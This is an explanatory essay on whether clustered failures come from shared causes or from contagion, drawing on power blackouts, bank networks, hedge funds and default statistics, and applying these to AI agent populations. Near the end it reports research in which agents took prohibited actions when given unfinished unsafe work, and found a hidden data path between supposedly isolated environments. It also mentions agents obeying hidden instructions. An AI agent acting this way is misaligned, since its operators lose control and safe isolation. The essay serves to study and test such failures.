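The shared cause also made the rule that the grid must survive any single loss less effective. According to the Task Force's modelling, the grid met that standard until the first line failed. FirstEnergy then had 30 minutes to rebuild its reserve, but the second line failed after 26 minutes. Half an hour is a reasonable allowance for independent failures, but these had the same cause.

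FirstEnergy would not have used the time anyway, because its alarm software had stopped working at 14:14 and the control room hadn't noticed. The fault tripped no lines, but it meant that operators got no alarm when any line tripped. When neighbouring utilities and a nuclear plant telephoned to report trouble, the operators saw no alarms and assumed that the problem was elsewhere. One of them said of a neighbouring company, "AEP must have lost some major stuff."

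As the large lines failed, their load moved to smaller ones, and sixteen of those eventually tripped. At 16:05:57 another large line, Sammis–Star, disconnected even though it hadn't touched anything. It was carrying more than 120% of its rating, and its relay measured high current and low voltage, the same pattern a distant short circuit produces. The Task Force concluded that shedding 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before then would have prevented the blackout, which interrupted 61,800 MW. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

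The relays helped the cascade travel so far. Many of the key lines that tripped in the next five minutes had backup relays that detect faults well beyond the end of their own line, in case a nearer relay fails. Like the relay on Sammis–Star, these relays responded to overloads as they would to faults. Each trip passed extra load to other lines, and many of those lines shared a weakness that made the next trip more likely. The example of agents that obey hidden instructions has the same combination of contagion and a shared weakness.

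The cascade stopped partly because the trips broke the grid into separate islands. Most of New England kept its power because its island had enough generation to match demand, with help from automatic load shedding. Other islands had too little generation and went dark. To the south and west, denser networks with higher-voltage lines absorbed the surges.

### April 2025: a cascade of high voltage

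At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The voltage in Spain was too high, partly because some lines were carrying too little power, whereas the lines in Ohio had been overloaded.

Voltage depends on reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines raise the voltage by producing reactive power, and generators can lower it by absorbing some. Shortly before the blackout, operators in Spain and France calmed two episodes of oscillation by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this also left the lines more lightly loaded.

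The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, gives the sequence that followed. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped and disconnected 355 MW of generation. Nineteen seconds later, another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz, and within two more seconds 928 MW disconnected across several provinces. Each plant had been absorbing reactive power, so its loss raised the voltage at the others until their own protection disconnected them. By 12:33:21 Spain had lost its alternating-current lines to France and Morocco.

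This was contagion through shared-environment coupling. Each plant affected the voltage that the other plants' protection systems were measuring, even though the plants sent each other no signals.

Spain's generators shared the conditions that made the contagion possible. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts at times, compared with 420 in the rest of Europe. Its generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. This left little or no margin between the highest permitted voltage and the voltage at which plants could lawfully disconnect. Some plants were set to disconnect below the required level, or without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass.

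Spanish rules also required wind and solar plants to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of voltage. When large plants cut their output by about 500 MW just after 12:32, they absorbed less just when the grid needed them to absorb more. Several conventional generators met their targets for reactive power less than 75% of the time. Spain also had shunt reactors, large coils that could absorb excess reactive power, but staff had to switch them by hand. Only about 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32, partly because operators had disconnected some when the oscillations pulled the voltage down.

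The panel's simulations showed that changing one of these shared arrangements, by keeping a larger reserve of reactive power, could have prevented the cascade. The panel recommends automatic reactors, a voltage limit of 420 kilovolts, checks on protection settings, and power plants that respond directly to the voltage.

Load shedding could have contained the failure in Ohio, but it didn't contain the one in Spain. Spain's automatic system disconnected customers as intended, but it was designed for a shortage of generation. Disconnecting customers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. An operator therefore can't choose a remedy just by identifying a failure as contagion, and also needs to know what is passing from one part of the grid to the next.

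UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) rejects claims by some commentators that too much renewable energy or too little inertia caused the blackout. Inertia is the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in speed. The panel's simulations support the paper on inertia, since more of it would not have kept Spain's grid synchronized with the rest of Europe's. The rules for operating wind and solar plants did contribute to the blackout, but Spain can change those rules without giving up the plants.

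The panel could not classify every disconnection as either common-cause or contagion. Many plants reached the grid through substations that other companies owned, and EPRI, an American power research institute, notes that overvoltage protection disconnected these substations during the cascade. Each substation's disconnection cut off all the plants behind it at once. If plants are the units being counted, that is a common-cause failure, even if an earlier trip had raised the voltage. For other plants, the evidence is missing. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's admission that some plant owners had no fault recordings and that many clocks were not synchronised well enough to establish the order of events. Nobody can tell whether the voltage was already high enough to disconnect those plants or whether another plant's failure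 pushed it over the limit.

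## Do banks fail together because they owe each other money or because they hold the same assets?

Banks lend to one another, and a failure can spread through these links because a bank that can't pay its debts may leave its lenders unable to pay theirs. Banks also hold similar assets, such as mortgages and government bonds. These shared holdings are a coupling factor, because a fall in the price of those assets hurts all the banks at once.

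Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, gave the standard rule for working out who can pay whom. Each bank pays the lesser of what it owes and what it has:

payment by bank i = min(debts of i, outside assets of i + payments to i from other banks)

If a bank can't pay in full, its owners get nothing and each lender gets the same fraction of its claim.

Suppose bank A owes bank B 100, and B owes bank C 100. A had outside assets of 100, but a loss has cut them to 60. B has outside assets of 20 and C has 50. A pays B 60, which gives B a total of 80, and B pays all of it to C. C ends up with 130 instead of 150. A's shortfall was 40, of which B lost 20 and C lost the other 20.

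Banks can also owe each other money in a circle, so that no bank's payment can be calculated before the others. The solution is to start by assuming that every bank pays in full, recalculate what each can afford, and repeat until the payments stop falling. In the example, only A falls short in the first round, because the calculation still assumes that B receives 100 from A. B falls short in the second round. Eisenberg and Noe proved that a consistent set of payments always exists and that, under mild conditions, there is only one. The rounds also separate seed failures from contagion, because a bank that falls short in the first round would have failed even if all its borrowers had paid.

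In a variation of this example, the banks owe each other nothing. A and B each owe 100 to outside depositors instead, and all three banks hold the same bond. A holds 100 of the bond, B holds 100 of it plus 20 in cash, and C holds 50 of it plus 100 in cash. The bond's price then falls by 40%.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owes | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Has before the loss | 100 | 120 | 150 |
| Has after A loses 40, with debts between banks | 60 | 80 | 130 |
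| Has after the bond falls 40%, with no such debts | 60 | 80 | 130 |

The two cases produce the same balance sheets but need different remedies. In the chain of debts, the outside loss was only 40, and giving A 40 would save both A and B and repay C in full. With the shared bond, the banks lost 100 in total, and giving A 40 would not help B. Limiting how much B could lend to A would have helped only in the chain.

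### When debts absorb losses and when they spread them

*Financial Contagion* (Allen and Gale, 2000) models banks that insure themselves by holding claims on banks in other regions, since depositors in one region may want more cash than usual while those in another want less. This works as long as the total demand for cash doesn't exceed the supply. If it does, even a small shortage in one region can spread to other regions through the same claims. In the model, the system is more robust when every bank has claims on every other, because more banks then share any loss.

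*Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) showed that this holds only for small losses. Imagine ten banks that each earn 21 and owe their depositors 20, which leaves each with 1 to spare. Each bank also owes other banks 50 and is owed 50 by them, and it must pay its depositors first. One bank's earnings then drop by 8, which leaves it 7 short of what it owes.

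If that bank borrowed equally from the other nine, each of them loses about 0.78, which it can cover, so no other bank fails. If the banks instead form a ring, with each owing its whole 50 to one neighbour, the first neighbour loses 7, uses its spare 1 and passes on a shortfall of 6. The next passes on 5, and seven banks fail before the loss runs out.

If the first bank's earnings drop by 15 instead, it is 14 short, and the other nine have only 9 to spare between them. So all ten fail, whether they form a ring or all lend to one another.

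| Arrangement of the ten banks | Banks that fail after a loss of 8 | Banks that fail after a loss of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 7 | 10 |
| Every bank lends to every other | 1 | 10 |
| Two separate groups of five, fully linked inside | 5 | 5 |

The fully linked network is the safest arrangement until the loss exceeds n(a − v), when it becomes one of the two worst. Here n is the number of banks, a is what each normally earns and v is what each owes depositors. With 10 banks and a − v = 1, the threshold is 10.

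Segmentation, as in the two groups of five, contains the larger loss but makes the smaller one worse, because only four other banks can share it. It also moves part of the larger loss to depositors. After a loss of 15, depositors at the first bank lose 10 if the banks are in two groups, compared with 5 if all ten are linked. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore count depositors and other senior creditors as a second shock absorber, alongside the banks' spare money.

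The threshold also depends on how many banks lose money at the same time. If two of the ten banks each lose 8, the threshold halves to 5 per bank, and every bank in the fully linked network fails. A shared exposure that hits several banks at once can therefore cause debts between banks to spread losses they would normally absorb.

Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England had called such networks "robust-yet-fragile". *Contagion in financial networks* (Gai and Kapadia, 2010) found the same tendency in a model that allows any pattern of links. Contagion was unlikely, but it could spread extremely widely when it occurred. Suppose a bank with a net worth of 4 has lent 20 in equal amounts. If it lent to four banks, it loses 5 when one defaults and is ruined. If it lent to ten, it loses only 2 from one default, but three at once ruin it, and a bank with ten borrowers is more exposed when many banks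 are failing. Gai and Kapadia concluded that nobody should have been reassured when the financial system survived fairly large shocks before 2007.

The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform after the 2008 crisis, limits a firm's exposure to any one counterparty. Acemoglu and colleagues warn that limits designed for small shocks may be counterproductive if shocks turn out to be large.

### Austrian banks and the case for shared exposure

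Elsinger, Lehar and Summer (2006), in *Risk Assessment for Banking Systems*, compared the two explanations using data on all Austrian banks. They simulated many possible quarters in which changes in market prices and losses on loans affected each bank according to what it held. They then applied a clearing rule to the debts between the banks, some of which they observed and the rest of which they estimated. They called a default fundamental if the bank failed because of its own losses on markets and loans, and contagious if it failed because another bank hadn't paid it.

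Elsinger and colleagues concluded that correlation between banks' assets, rather than contagion, was the main source of risk to the banking system. Contagion occurred in 0.863% of the simulated quarters if insolvent banks paid other banks nothing, and in 0.045% if they paid out everything they had left. They added that contagion, though rare, could still wipe out a major part of the system.

In one version of the simulation, Elsinger and colleagues added operational losses, such as those from fraud and broken systems. They again assumed that insolvent banks pay nothing, and the results show when contagion happens.

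| Fundamental defaults in the quarter | Share of all quarters | Chance of contagion in such a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 98.13% | 0.06% |
| 6–10 | 0.775% | 24% |
| 11–20 | 0.57% | 36% |
| 21–50 | 0.405% | 84% |
| More than 50 | 0.12% | 100% |

Contagion rarely followed when only a few banks had failed from their own losses. It usually required a shared loss that ruined many banks and presumably weakened the rest. In another version, Elsinger and colleagues made the largest market losses coincide with the largest loan losses, which raised the frequency of contagion from 0.863% to 1.305%. A regulator who reduced the banks' shared exposure would therefore also reduce contagion, even if the debts between banks stayed the same.

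Contagion looks more important in the results for individual banks. If insolvent banks paid nothing, the median bank's chance of failing in a quarter was 0.54%, and the median chance of failing through contagion was also 0.54%. A typical Austrian bank was therefore much more likely to fail because of other banks than because of its own losses. Shared losses largely determined whether a crisis began, but contagion could determine how many banks it reached. If insolvent banks paid out what they had, both medians rounded to 0.00%. A quick and cheap bankruptcy procedure would thus remove most of the contagion, though it would not prevent the original losses.

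Elsinger and colleagues also tested what would happen if each bank spread its loans as evenly as possible over all the others. Contagion became more common, occurring in 2.02% of quarters if insolvent banks paid nothing and 0.92% if they paid what they had. Allen and Gale's result suggests the opposite, but the increase fits the finding that dense links do harm when losses are large or numerous.

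The exact percentages depend on the assumptions. Data from September 2000 gave 1.318% instead of 0.863%, and measuring market losses over three months instead of ten trading days gave 3.179%.

### How much damage can one bank do?

Glasserman and Young (2013), in *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?*, found a limit on contagion that doesn't require knowing who owes what to whom. Consider a bank with a net worth of 10 and outside assets of 250. The most it can lose on those assets is 250. Its owners bear the first 10 and its creditors bear the other 240. If other banks hold 15% of its debts, they lose at most 36 between them. A group of banks with a combined net worth of more than 36 can't all fail as a result, whatever the pattern of debts among them. In general, the limit is

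w × β × (λ − 1)

where w is the bank's net worth, β is the share of its debts that other financial institutions hold, and λ is its outside assets divided by its net worth.

Glasserman and Young estimated these quantities for the 50 largest banks in Europe's 2011 stress test. On average, the limit was 3.2 times the bank's own net worth, and a bank would reach it only by losing all its outside assets. Much smaller direct losses can make the same banks fail. In one of their examples, a bank at the center of the network owes money to four smaller ones. It would have to lose more than 80 of its 150 in outside assets to make all four fail. But if all five banks held the same asset, a price fall of just over 10% would be enough, even with no debts between them.

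They also compared the network with the same banks after removing all debts between them and adjusting their balance sheets to keep each bank's net worth unchanged. If no bank has more than a 1% chance of losing its entire net worth directly, the network adds at most 1.75% to expected losses. Under that condition, for a broad class of loss distributions, the expected loss beyond the banks' net worth is at most 1% of the total expected loss. No bank in the data owed more than 43% of its debts to other financial institutions, so each euro of unpaid debt causes at most another 0.43 euros of unpaid debt, then 0.43² euros, and so on, for a total of at most 1/(1 − 0.43), or about 1.75 euros. Multiplying the 1% by 1.75 gives the limit. If bankruptcy costs equal half of each shortfall, the limit rises to 4.2%.

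These limits are less reassuring about a crisis than about normal times. If each bank had a 10% chance of losing its net worth, the network could add up to 17.5% under the first formula. The class of distributions also excludes those with very fat tails, where a loss that is already large is quite likely to be much larger.

Another reason Glasserman and Young find less contagion than Acemoglu and colleagues is that they assume a different order of payment. In their model, banks and outside creditors share a shortfall in proportion to what they are owed, so other banks bear only about 15% of it on average. In the ten-bank example above, depositors are paid first, so other banks bear the whole loss until their claims are wiped out. Glasserman and Young object that individuals and ordinary companies also hold bank debt, so the type of lender is a poor guide to who gets paid first.

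### What these estimates leave out

Under the clearing rule, a bank harms its lenders only when it defaults, but real lenders react earlier. They may withdraw their money in a run, which can ruin a bank that would otherwise have survived. They may also keep lending but write down the value of their loans because the borrower looks weaker. Glasserman and Young cite an estimate by the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, that such write-downs made up about two-thirds of the losses attributed to counterparty credit risk in the 2007–2009 crisis, and actual defaults only about a third. They therefore regard lost confidence as a considerably more important channel of contagion than a chain of unpaid debts.

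Their model and that of Acemoglu and colleagues also omit fire sales, in which banks that need cash sell assets quickly and drive down the price. In the Austrian study, Elsinger and colleagues drew their market losses from historical price changes and treated them as coming from outside the banking system, but banks' own selling may have caused part of those changes. Such a simulation counts the resulting losses as shared exposure, although some of them spread from one bank to another through the market. The evidence that debts between banks matter less than common holdings is therefore stronger than the evidence that contagion matters less than common causes.

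### Fire sales

*Vulnerable banks* (Greenwood, Landier and Thesmar, 2015) models how selling assets spreads losses. Banks usually aim for a certain ratio of assets to net worth. A bank with assets of 100 and debts of 90 has a net worth of 10, so its ratio is ten. If it loses 2, it has assets of 98 and a net worth of 8, and the ratio rises above 12. To return to ten, it has to sell assets worth 18, nine times its loss, and use the money to repay debt, which leaves it with assets of 80.

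Suppose ten such banks hold 1,000 of the same asset between them, and every 100 sold lowers its price by 0.5%. Selling 18 lowers the price by 0.09%, which costs the ten banks 0.9 in total. They then sell too, and each round of losses is about 45% as large as the one before. The original loss of 2 grows to about 3.6. If every 100 sold lowered the price by 1%, it would grow to about 20. Above about 1.1%, each round would be larger than the last until new buyers appeared or the banks ran out of assets to sell. The ratio between rounds is similar to a branching ratio, but it is based on money lost instead of the number of failures.

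This is shared-environment coupling, like the rising voltage that disconnected power plants in Spain. The common asset is both the coupling factor and the path. Banning loans between the ten banks would make no difference. Giving the first bank 2 in new capital would prevent the sales, and an outside buyer could keep the sales from lowering the price. Lower debts would also help, since a bank with assets of 100 and a net worth of 20 would have to sell only 8 after a loss of 2. Holding a wider range of assets is less certain to help, because it may make a bank safer on its own but more like every other bank.

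Greenwood and colleagues applied their model to European banks that were exposed to risky government debt in 2010 and 2011. For each bank, they calculated how much it would suffer if the whole system sold assets and how much its own selling would hurt the others. A regulator needs both figures because giving capital to the most exposed bank might do little to protect the rest. They also evaluated rescues with the model, including injections of capital and mergers of good banks with bad ones.

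Losses from debts and from common assets can also reinforce each other. A bank ruined by falling asset prices stops paying its lenders, and those lenders may have to sell assets too. *How interbank lending amplifies overlapping portfolio contagion* (2013), another study of the Austrian banks, found that loans between banks could greatly amplify the contagion caused by overlapping holdings in some conditions. Simulations that include only the debts would miss this effect.

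### The quantitative funds in August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, some of the most successful hedge funds reported record losses. The losses seemed concentrated among funds that used statistical models to choose shares. These funds bought shares that their models rated as cheap and sold short those rated as expensive, borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. A fund could protect itself against a rise or fall in the whole market by holding equal amounts of each.

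Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, proposed that one or more large funds of this type had closed their positions quickly. To close its positions, a fund sells its cheap shares and buys back its expensive ones. This pushes the cheap shares down and the expensive ones up, so every fund with similar positions loses on both. Suppose a fund with capital of 100 holds 400 of cheap shares and has sold short 400 of expensive ones. If prices move against it by 2% on each side, it loses 16% of its capital, even if the overall market hardly moves. It may then have to close positions too.

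Because the losses came so fast, Khandani and Lo thought the first sale was probably forced. A likely seller was a fund or bank trading desk with several strategies that needed cash for a margin call (a lender's demand for more collateral) or wanted to reduce its risk. Such a seller could have lost money on something unrelated to shares and still passed the loss on to funds that held only shares. The funds didn't have to owe each other anything or even know of each other, and the same would be true of AI traders with similar strategies.

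Khandani and Lo tested the idea by simulating a simple trading strategy and comparing its returns with hedge fund data. Later, using records of individual trades, Khandani and Lo (2011) dated a small sell-off to 1 August, between 10:45 and 11:30, and a longer one to 6 August, from the market's opening until 13:00. They attributed the losses to two developments. Funds had been reducing their positions throughout July and the first week of August, and from 8 August the traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell temporarily withdrew their capital. With fewer buyers available, each sale would have moved prices further.

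This account is an inference, because Khandani and Lo worked from simulated portfolios and market data and could not identify the fund that sold first. The funds might instead have lost money separately because their models were all wrong about the same news, which would be a common-cause failure. The best evidence against this is the strategies' sharp rebound on 10 August. Prices often recover when forced selling stops, but there is no reason to expect a recovery after bad news about a company's value. Statisticians who look for contagion in records of corporate default have no comparable rebound to use as evidence.

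## How can data show whether failures were shared or spread?

Common causes and contagion both make failures cluster in time and among linked parts, so we can't tell from a cluster alone which one caused it. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate this with two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Joey's example may have inspired Ian. They may have become friends because they both love roller-coasters, and the thrill-seeking behind that love also makes them jump. Or both may have been on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in November 1940 as it was collapsing, when jumping was safer than staying. Restraining Joey would tend to keep Ian on the bridge only if Joey influenced him.

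### Similar neighbours

Homophily is the tendency of similar individuals to form links. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) discusses it alongside environmental confounding, in which linked people share surroundings that affect them both. Both problems are likely among AI agents, because companies tend to link agents that do similar work.

Suppose half of a company's agents process scanned invoices and each fail on 10% of days, while the other half process typed invoices and each fail on 1%. No agent affects any other, but 90% of the message links join agents that do the same kind of work. An agent whose neighbour failed yesterday then has an 8.4% chance of failing today, compared with 5.3% if the neighbour was fine. This is because a neighbour that failed probably handles scans, so the agent linked to it probably does too. Failures seem to spread along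 the links from one day to the next, but cutting the links would not prevent any of them.

Shalizi and Thomas prove more generally that if an unrecorded trait affects both who has links to whom and who fails, observational data can't separate contagion from similarity without strong assumptions. Controlling for each individual's own history doesn't solve the problem, and neither does assuming that the variables are linearly related.

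Shalizi and Thomas also showed that a popular test can suggest influence where there is none. Christakis and Fowler, who studied the apparent spread of obesity among friends, looked at one-sided friendships, in which Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian. If Joey's weight predicts Ian's later weight better than Ian's weight predicts Joey's, that suggests Joey influences Ian. Shalizi and Thomas found the same asymmetry in a simulated network with no influence. It can arise when the people whom others name differ systematically from the people who name them.

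One way to separate influence from similarity is to record the traits that matter. Aral and colleagues studied how an online service spread among users of a messaging program and matched the users on 46 characteristics, though one they didn't record could still have misled them. Another way is to compare a person's behaviour with that of a friend and that of someone just as similar who could not have influenced the person. If the person's behaviour tracks the friend's more closely, the difference is presumably due to influence. A company could make the same comparison between agents that exchange messages and equally similar agents that don't.

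Influence from a whole group is no easier to detect. Manski, in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, published in 1993, asked whether data on behaviour can show that people respond to how common that behaviour is in their own group. Suppose a fraction s of each team's invoices are scans. In one company, agents don't affect each other, and each team's failure rate is 0.2s. In another, agents pick up one another's errors, and the rate is 0.1s plus half the team's average failure rate:

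rate = 0.1s + 0.5 × rate, so rate = 0.2s

The two companies' records match for every team, whatever its share of scans, but ending the influence between agents would halve the failures in the second company and have no effect in the first. Manski called this the reflection problem, because it is hard to tell from movement alone whether a person controls their image in a mirror or the image controls the person.

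A jump in correlation during a crisis is weak evidence of contagion too. Suppose share prices in country B move by half as much as those in country A, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1% a day. If A's daily moves also have a standard deviation of 1%, the correlation between the two markets is 0.45. If A's standard deviation triples, the correlation rises to 0.83, even though B still responds by half. The economists Kristin Forbes and Roberto Rigobon made this point in 2002. To test whether the link has changed, an analyst should therefore estimate the size of B's response rather than the correlation.

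### Why companies default in clusters

Corporate defaults are the most thoroughly argued case. *Common Failings* (Das, Duffie and colleagues, 2007) tested whether observable conditions could explain why US companies default in clusters, using data on 2,770 non-financial firms and 495 defaults between 1979 and 2004. For each firm and month, the researchers estimated a default rate from the firm's financial cushion, its recent share returns, interest rates and the stock market. If nothing else connects the firms, their defaults are independent given those rates.

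To test this, they measured time on a clock that runs faster when risk is high. The clock advances one unit each time the estimated default rates add up to one expected default. On this clock, independent defaults would follow a Poisson process, so the variance of the number of defaults per interval would equal the mean. The variance was instead 14.9 in intervals with eight expected defaults and 20.1 in intervals with ten. The observable factors still explained most of the clustering, since switching from calendar time to this clock removed about nine-tenths of the excess variance in the gaps between defaults.

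Das and colleagues acknowledged that the remainder could be contagion or a factor that the model left out. They found mild evidence that growth in industrial production was one such factor, but adding it to the model didn't remove the excess.

Lando and Nielsen (2010), in *Correlation in corporate defaults*, analyzed almost the same defaults with a different set of factors, and the excess disappeared. Among other changes, they added industrial production and three balance-sheet measures, and replaced the short-term interest rate with the gap between long-term and short-term rates (Nielsen 2011, *Essays on Correlation Modelling*).

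Kramer and Löffler (2010), in *Corporate bond defaults are consistent with conditional independence*, traced some of the clustering in defaults to interest payment dates. More than half of the defaults in their data fell around the 1st or the 15th of the month. About 80% of the bonds they checked pay interest on one of those dates, and firms often default by missing a payment. After they allowed for this and estimated each month's rates only from earlier data, most of the tests no longer rejected independence. Failures among agents that all start a scheduled job at midnight would cluster in the same way.

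The test can also miss real contagion. Suppose a supplier's collapse reduces the value of a customer's assets, and this lower value raises the model's estimate of the customer's default rate. If the customer then defaults, the higher rate already accounts for it, and the test finds no excess defaults. Lando and Nielsen therefore regard the test mainly as a check on whether the analyst has estimated the default rates properly.

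### A hidden common factor

Duffie, Eckner and colleagues (2009), in *Frailty Correlated Default*, kept the idea of a common cause but allowed part of it to be unobserved. They multiplied every firm's default rate by a hidden common factor that drifts over time, which statisticians call frailty. They inferred its level from whether defaults were running above or below what the observable factors predicted. Defaults were persistently high from 1986 to 1991 and low in the mid-1990s. Between its lowest and highest points, frailty raised the average default rate by a factor of about two or more.

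Frailty matters most for extreme losses. Of 1,813 firms active at the start of 1998, 195 defaulted over the next five years. The frailty model gave about a 9% chance of at least that many defaults, whereas a model without frailty gave practically no chance.

A hidden factor can also look like contagion, because each failure is evidence about that factor. Suppose a software update has a 10% chance of containing a flaw. Each agent fails on 20% of days if the flaw is present and on 1% if it is not. Before any failures, an observer should give each agent a 2.9% chance of failing on a given day. After one agent fails, the observer should raise the chance that the update is flawed to 69% and the chance that a second agent fails to 14.1%. This is nearly five times the original estimate, even though the first failure had no effect on the second agent.

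Lindley and Singpurwalla (2002), in *On exchangeable, causal and cascading failures*, distinguish chance, which is a property of the parts, from probability, which describes what an observer believes about them. They start from exchangeable parts, meaning that the observer's probabilities would be the same if the parts swapped labels, and divide dependent failures into causal and cascading ones. In a common-cause failure, the dependence disappears once the observer knows the state of the shared cause. In a cascade, one failure changes the chance of the next, so some dependence remains even when the observer knows every shared condition.

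Lindley and Singpurwalla also argue that causal failures damage a system's reliability more than cascading ones, contrary to what they say many network designers believe. Their claim comes from a simple model of cascades and may not hold elsewhere. In the invoice example, the shared flaw and the spreading failure did almost exactly the same damage.

In finance, news about one firm can itself harm others. Enron's collapse in 2001 suggested that other firms might have false accounts too. Lenders may have responded by becoming warier of similar firms. That would be contagion, because it would leave those firms worse off, whereas a statistician's revised estimate alone would not. Schwenkler (2021) says in *Discussion of “Exploring the sources of loan default clustering using survival analysis with frailty”* that researchers now understand frailty to capture this kind of spread through information.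 An estimate of frailty may therefore include some contagion.

### Failures that trigger failures

To estimate contagion directly, statisticians use a self-exciting process, also called a Hawkes process, which seismologists have long used to study earthquakes and their aftershocks. The rate of failure at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ α e^(−β(t − tᵢ))

where μ is the rate of seed failures and the sum covers every earlier failure, at times tᵢ. Each failure raises the rate by α, and the effect then fades at speed β. The branching ratio is α/β. If μ is 0.5 a day, α is 0.3 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 0.6 and the long-run average is 0.5/(1 − 0.6), or 1.25 failures a day. Contagion accounts for 0.75 of these, so blocking it would prevent 60% of failures.

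A fluctuating common rate can also average 1.25 failures a day and produce bursts, but it rises and falls for outside reasons, so preventing one failure would not prevent any others. An analyst who fits a Hawkes model with a constant μ to such data will mistake busy periods for contagion. Letting μ vary helps, but if it can change as fast as a cascade grows, the fitted μ will also account for failures caused by contagion. Giesecke, Spiliopoulos and Sowers (2011) modelled loan portfolios using both a common risk factor and an impact from each default that fades with time.

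Azizpour, Giesecke and Schwenkler (2018), in *Exploring the sources of default clustering*, used US default data to estimate the effects of observable factors, frailty and contagion together. They rejected the hypothesis that the first two were enough to explain the clustering and found strong evidence of contagion. With all three in the model, the remaining clustering was insignificant. Sipics (2009), in *Financial Mathematics ’08*, described an early version of the work, which used data from 1970 to 2006 and found that contagion and frailty contributed about equally to the feedback from defaults. Schwenkler adds that models without frailty tend to understate future risk, while models without contagion give forecasts that are too spread out.

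Lando and Nielsen also fitted a Hawkes model, using their own data and factors, and found no evidence of contagion. They had first read the explanations in Moody's database of defaults and found almost none that mentioned a company outside the same corporate family. This is useful evidence against direct chains of failure, but such explanations might well omit a lender who became cautious after another firm's default. Nielsen's thesis also reports regressions in which earlier defaults somewhat influenced other firms' financial cushions.

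The 2018 study is the stronger test, because it allowed for a hidden common factor and Lando and Nielsen did not. But its estimate of contagion still depends on assumptions about how that factor behaves. More data on the timing of defaults would not remove this dependence, because no one can rerun the economy without a particular default.

### Rerunning an agent

If an operator has saved an AI agent's context and files, the operator can test whether a suspicious message caused the agent to fail by restarting the agent from just before it read the message, deleting the message and letting the agent continue. Shalizi and Thomas remark that researchers usually can't run this kind of experiment on people, let alone repeat it.

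A single replay proves little, because agents choose their words partly at random. But if the agent fails in 62 of 100 replays with the message and in 4 of 100 without it, the message raised its chance of failure by 58 percentage points, whatever the agent has in common with the sender. If another model given the same context fails equally often with the message, replacing the first model won't help.

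To replay a run accurately, the operator must also restore whatever the agent could read or change, such as a website that may have changed since. Deleting one message and rerunning one of its readers shows the message's effect on that reader only. To measure its effect on the population, the operator has to rerun all the agents, since each may now send different messages.

In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave agents either a normal task or a fragment of unfinished, unsafe work to continue. In four test setups, the agents took prohibited actions in 0–5% of normal tasks and in 40–95% of tasks with the fragment. A direct request for the same harmful result, with the same tools and target, was 5 to 45 percentage points less effective than the fragment, so the unfinished work had an effect beyond that of the harmful goal.

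Wu and colleagues also tested whether data could pass between two copies of a standard agent environment that were supposed to be separate. The copies shared a network, and data placed in one could be read from the other. Disconnecting the receiving copy from the network blocked the transfer but left its other functions working. The test involved no model, so it showed that a path existed but not that an agent would find it. Wu and colleagues did not observe a cascade. They also note that when agents converge on one message board, they may have used a hidden channel, received common inputs or discovered the board independently, and the convergence alone isn't enough to tell which.

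Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, measured influence precisely enough to predict whole cascades. Their agents decided whether to share a political post after seeing how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. Baumann and Starnini asked one small model 200 times for each combination of followed accounts and sharers. With one sharer among three accounts, an agent shared a post about gun rights 82% of the time and each of the other three posts at most 23% of the time. The number of followed accounts mattered as well as the fraction that had shared the post. With 2 sharers out of 10, agents shared at most 1% of the time, but with 20 out of 100, they shared 20–94% of the time, depending on the post.

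These measurements predicted the cascades in simulated networks of 1,000 agents, including how many initial sharers were needed to set off a large one. Predictions that ignored the number of accounts failed. The successful predictions worked in large part because the agents were simple. They had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers. An agent with a long context may respond to many things that the experiment did not vary.

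### A two-by-two experiment

A researcher can separate common causes from contagion in a whole population by varying both the links between agents and the models they run. For example, 20 agents could run the same set of tasks many times, with links on or off, and with either one model or an even mix of two. A mass failure is a run in which at least 16 agents fail. The table shows how often mass failures occur under five possible mechanisms, assuming that the two models are equally reliable and that their flaws show up independently of each other.

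| Mechanism | One model, links on | One model, links off | Two models, links on | Two models, links off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong instruction in the shared prompt | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Each model has its own flaw, and nothing spreads | 10% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Failures spread to any agent | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Failures spread only between agents on the same model | 10% | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |
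| Each model has its own flaw, and failures spread to any agent | 10% | 10% | 19% | 1% |

The first column is the same throughout, so a company that runs one model with its links on could not tell the five mechanisms apart by counting mass failures. The mechanisms differ in the other three columns. In the last row, adding a second model nearly doubles the number of mass failures, because a flaw in either model brings down all 20 agents. Cutting the links makes no difference with one model but reduces mass failures from 19% to 1% with two. A researcher who tested only one change at a time would conclude that neither helps.

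Real populations will mix these mechanisms. In the experiment, the researcher should test each model on its own to avoid crediting variety with the benefit of a better model. Turning off the links also removes any help the agents give each other, so replacing suspect messages with harmless ones is better than deleting them. The links must actually be off, and Wu and colleagues' discovery of a shared network shows that this is easy to get wrong. Wu and colleagues tested exposure and channels separately, and Baumann and Starnini used a single model, so neither study fills in all four columns.

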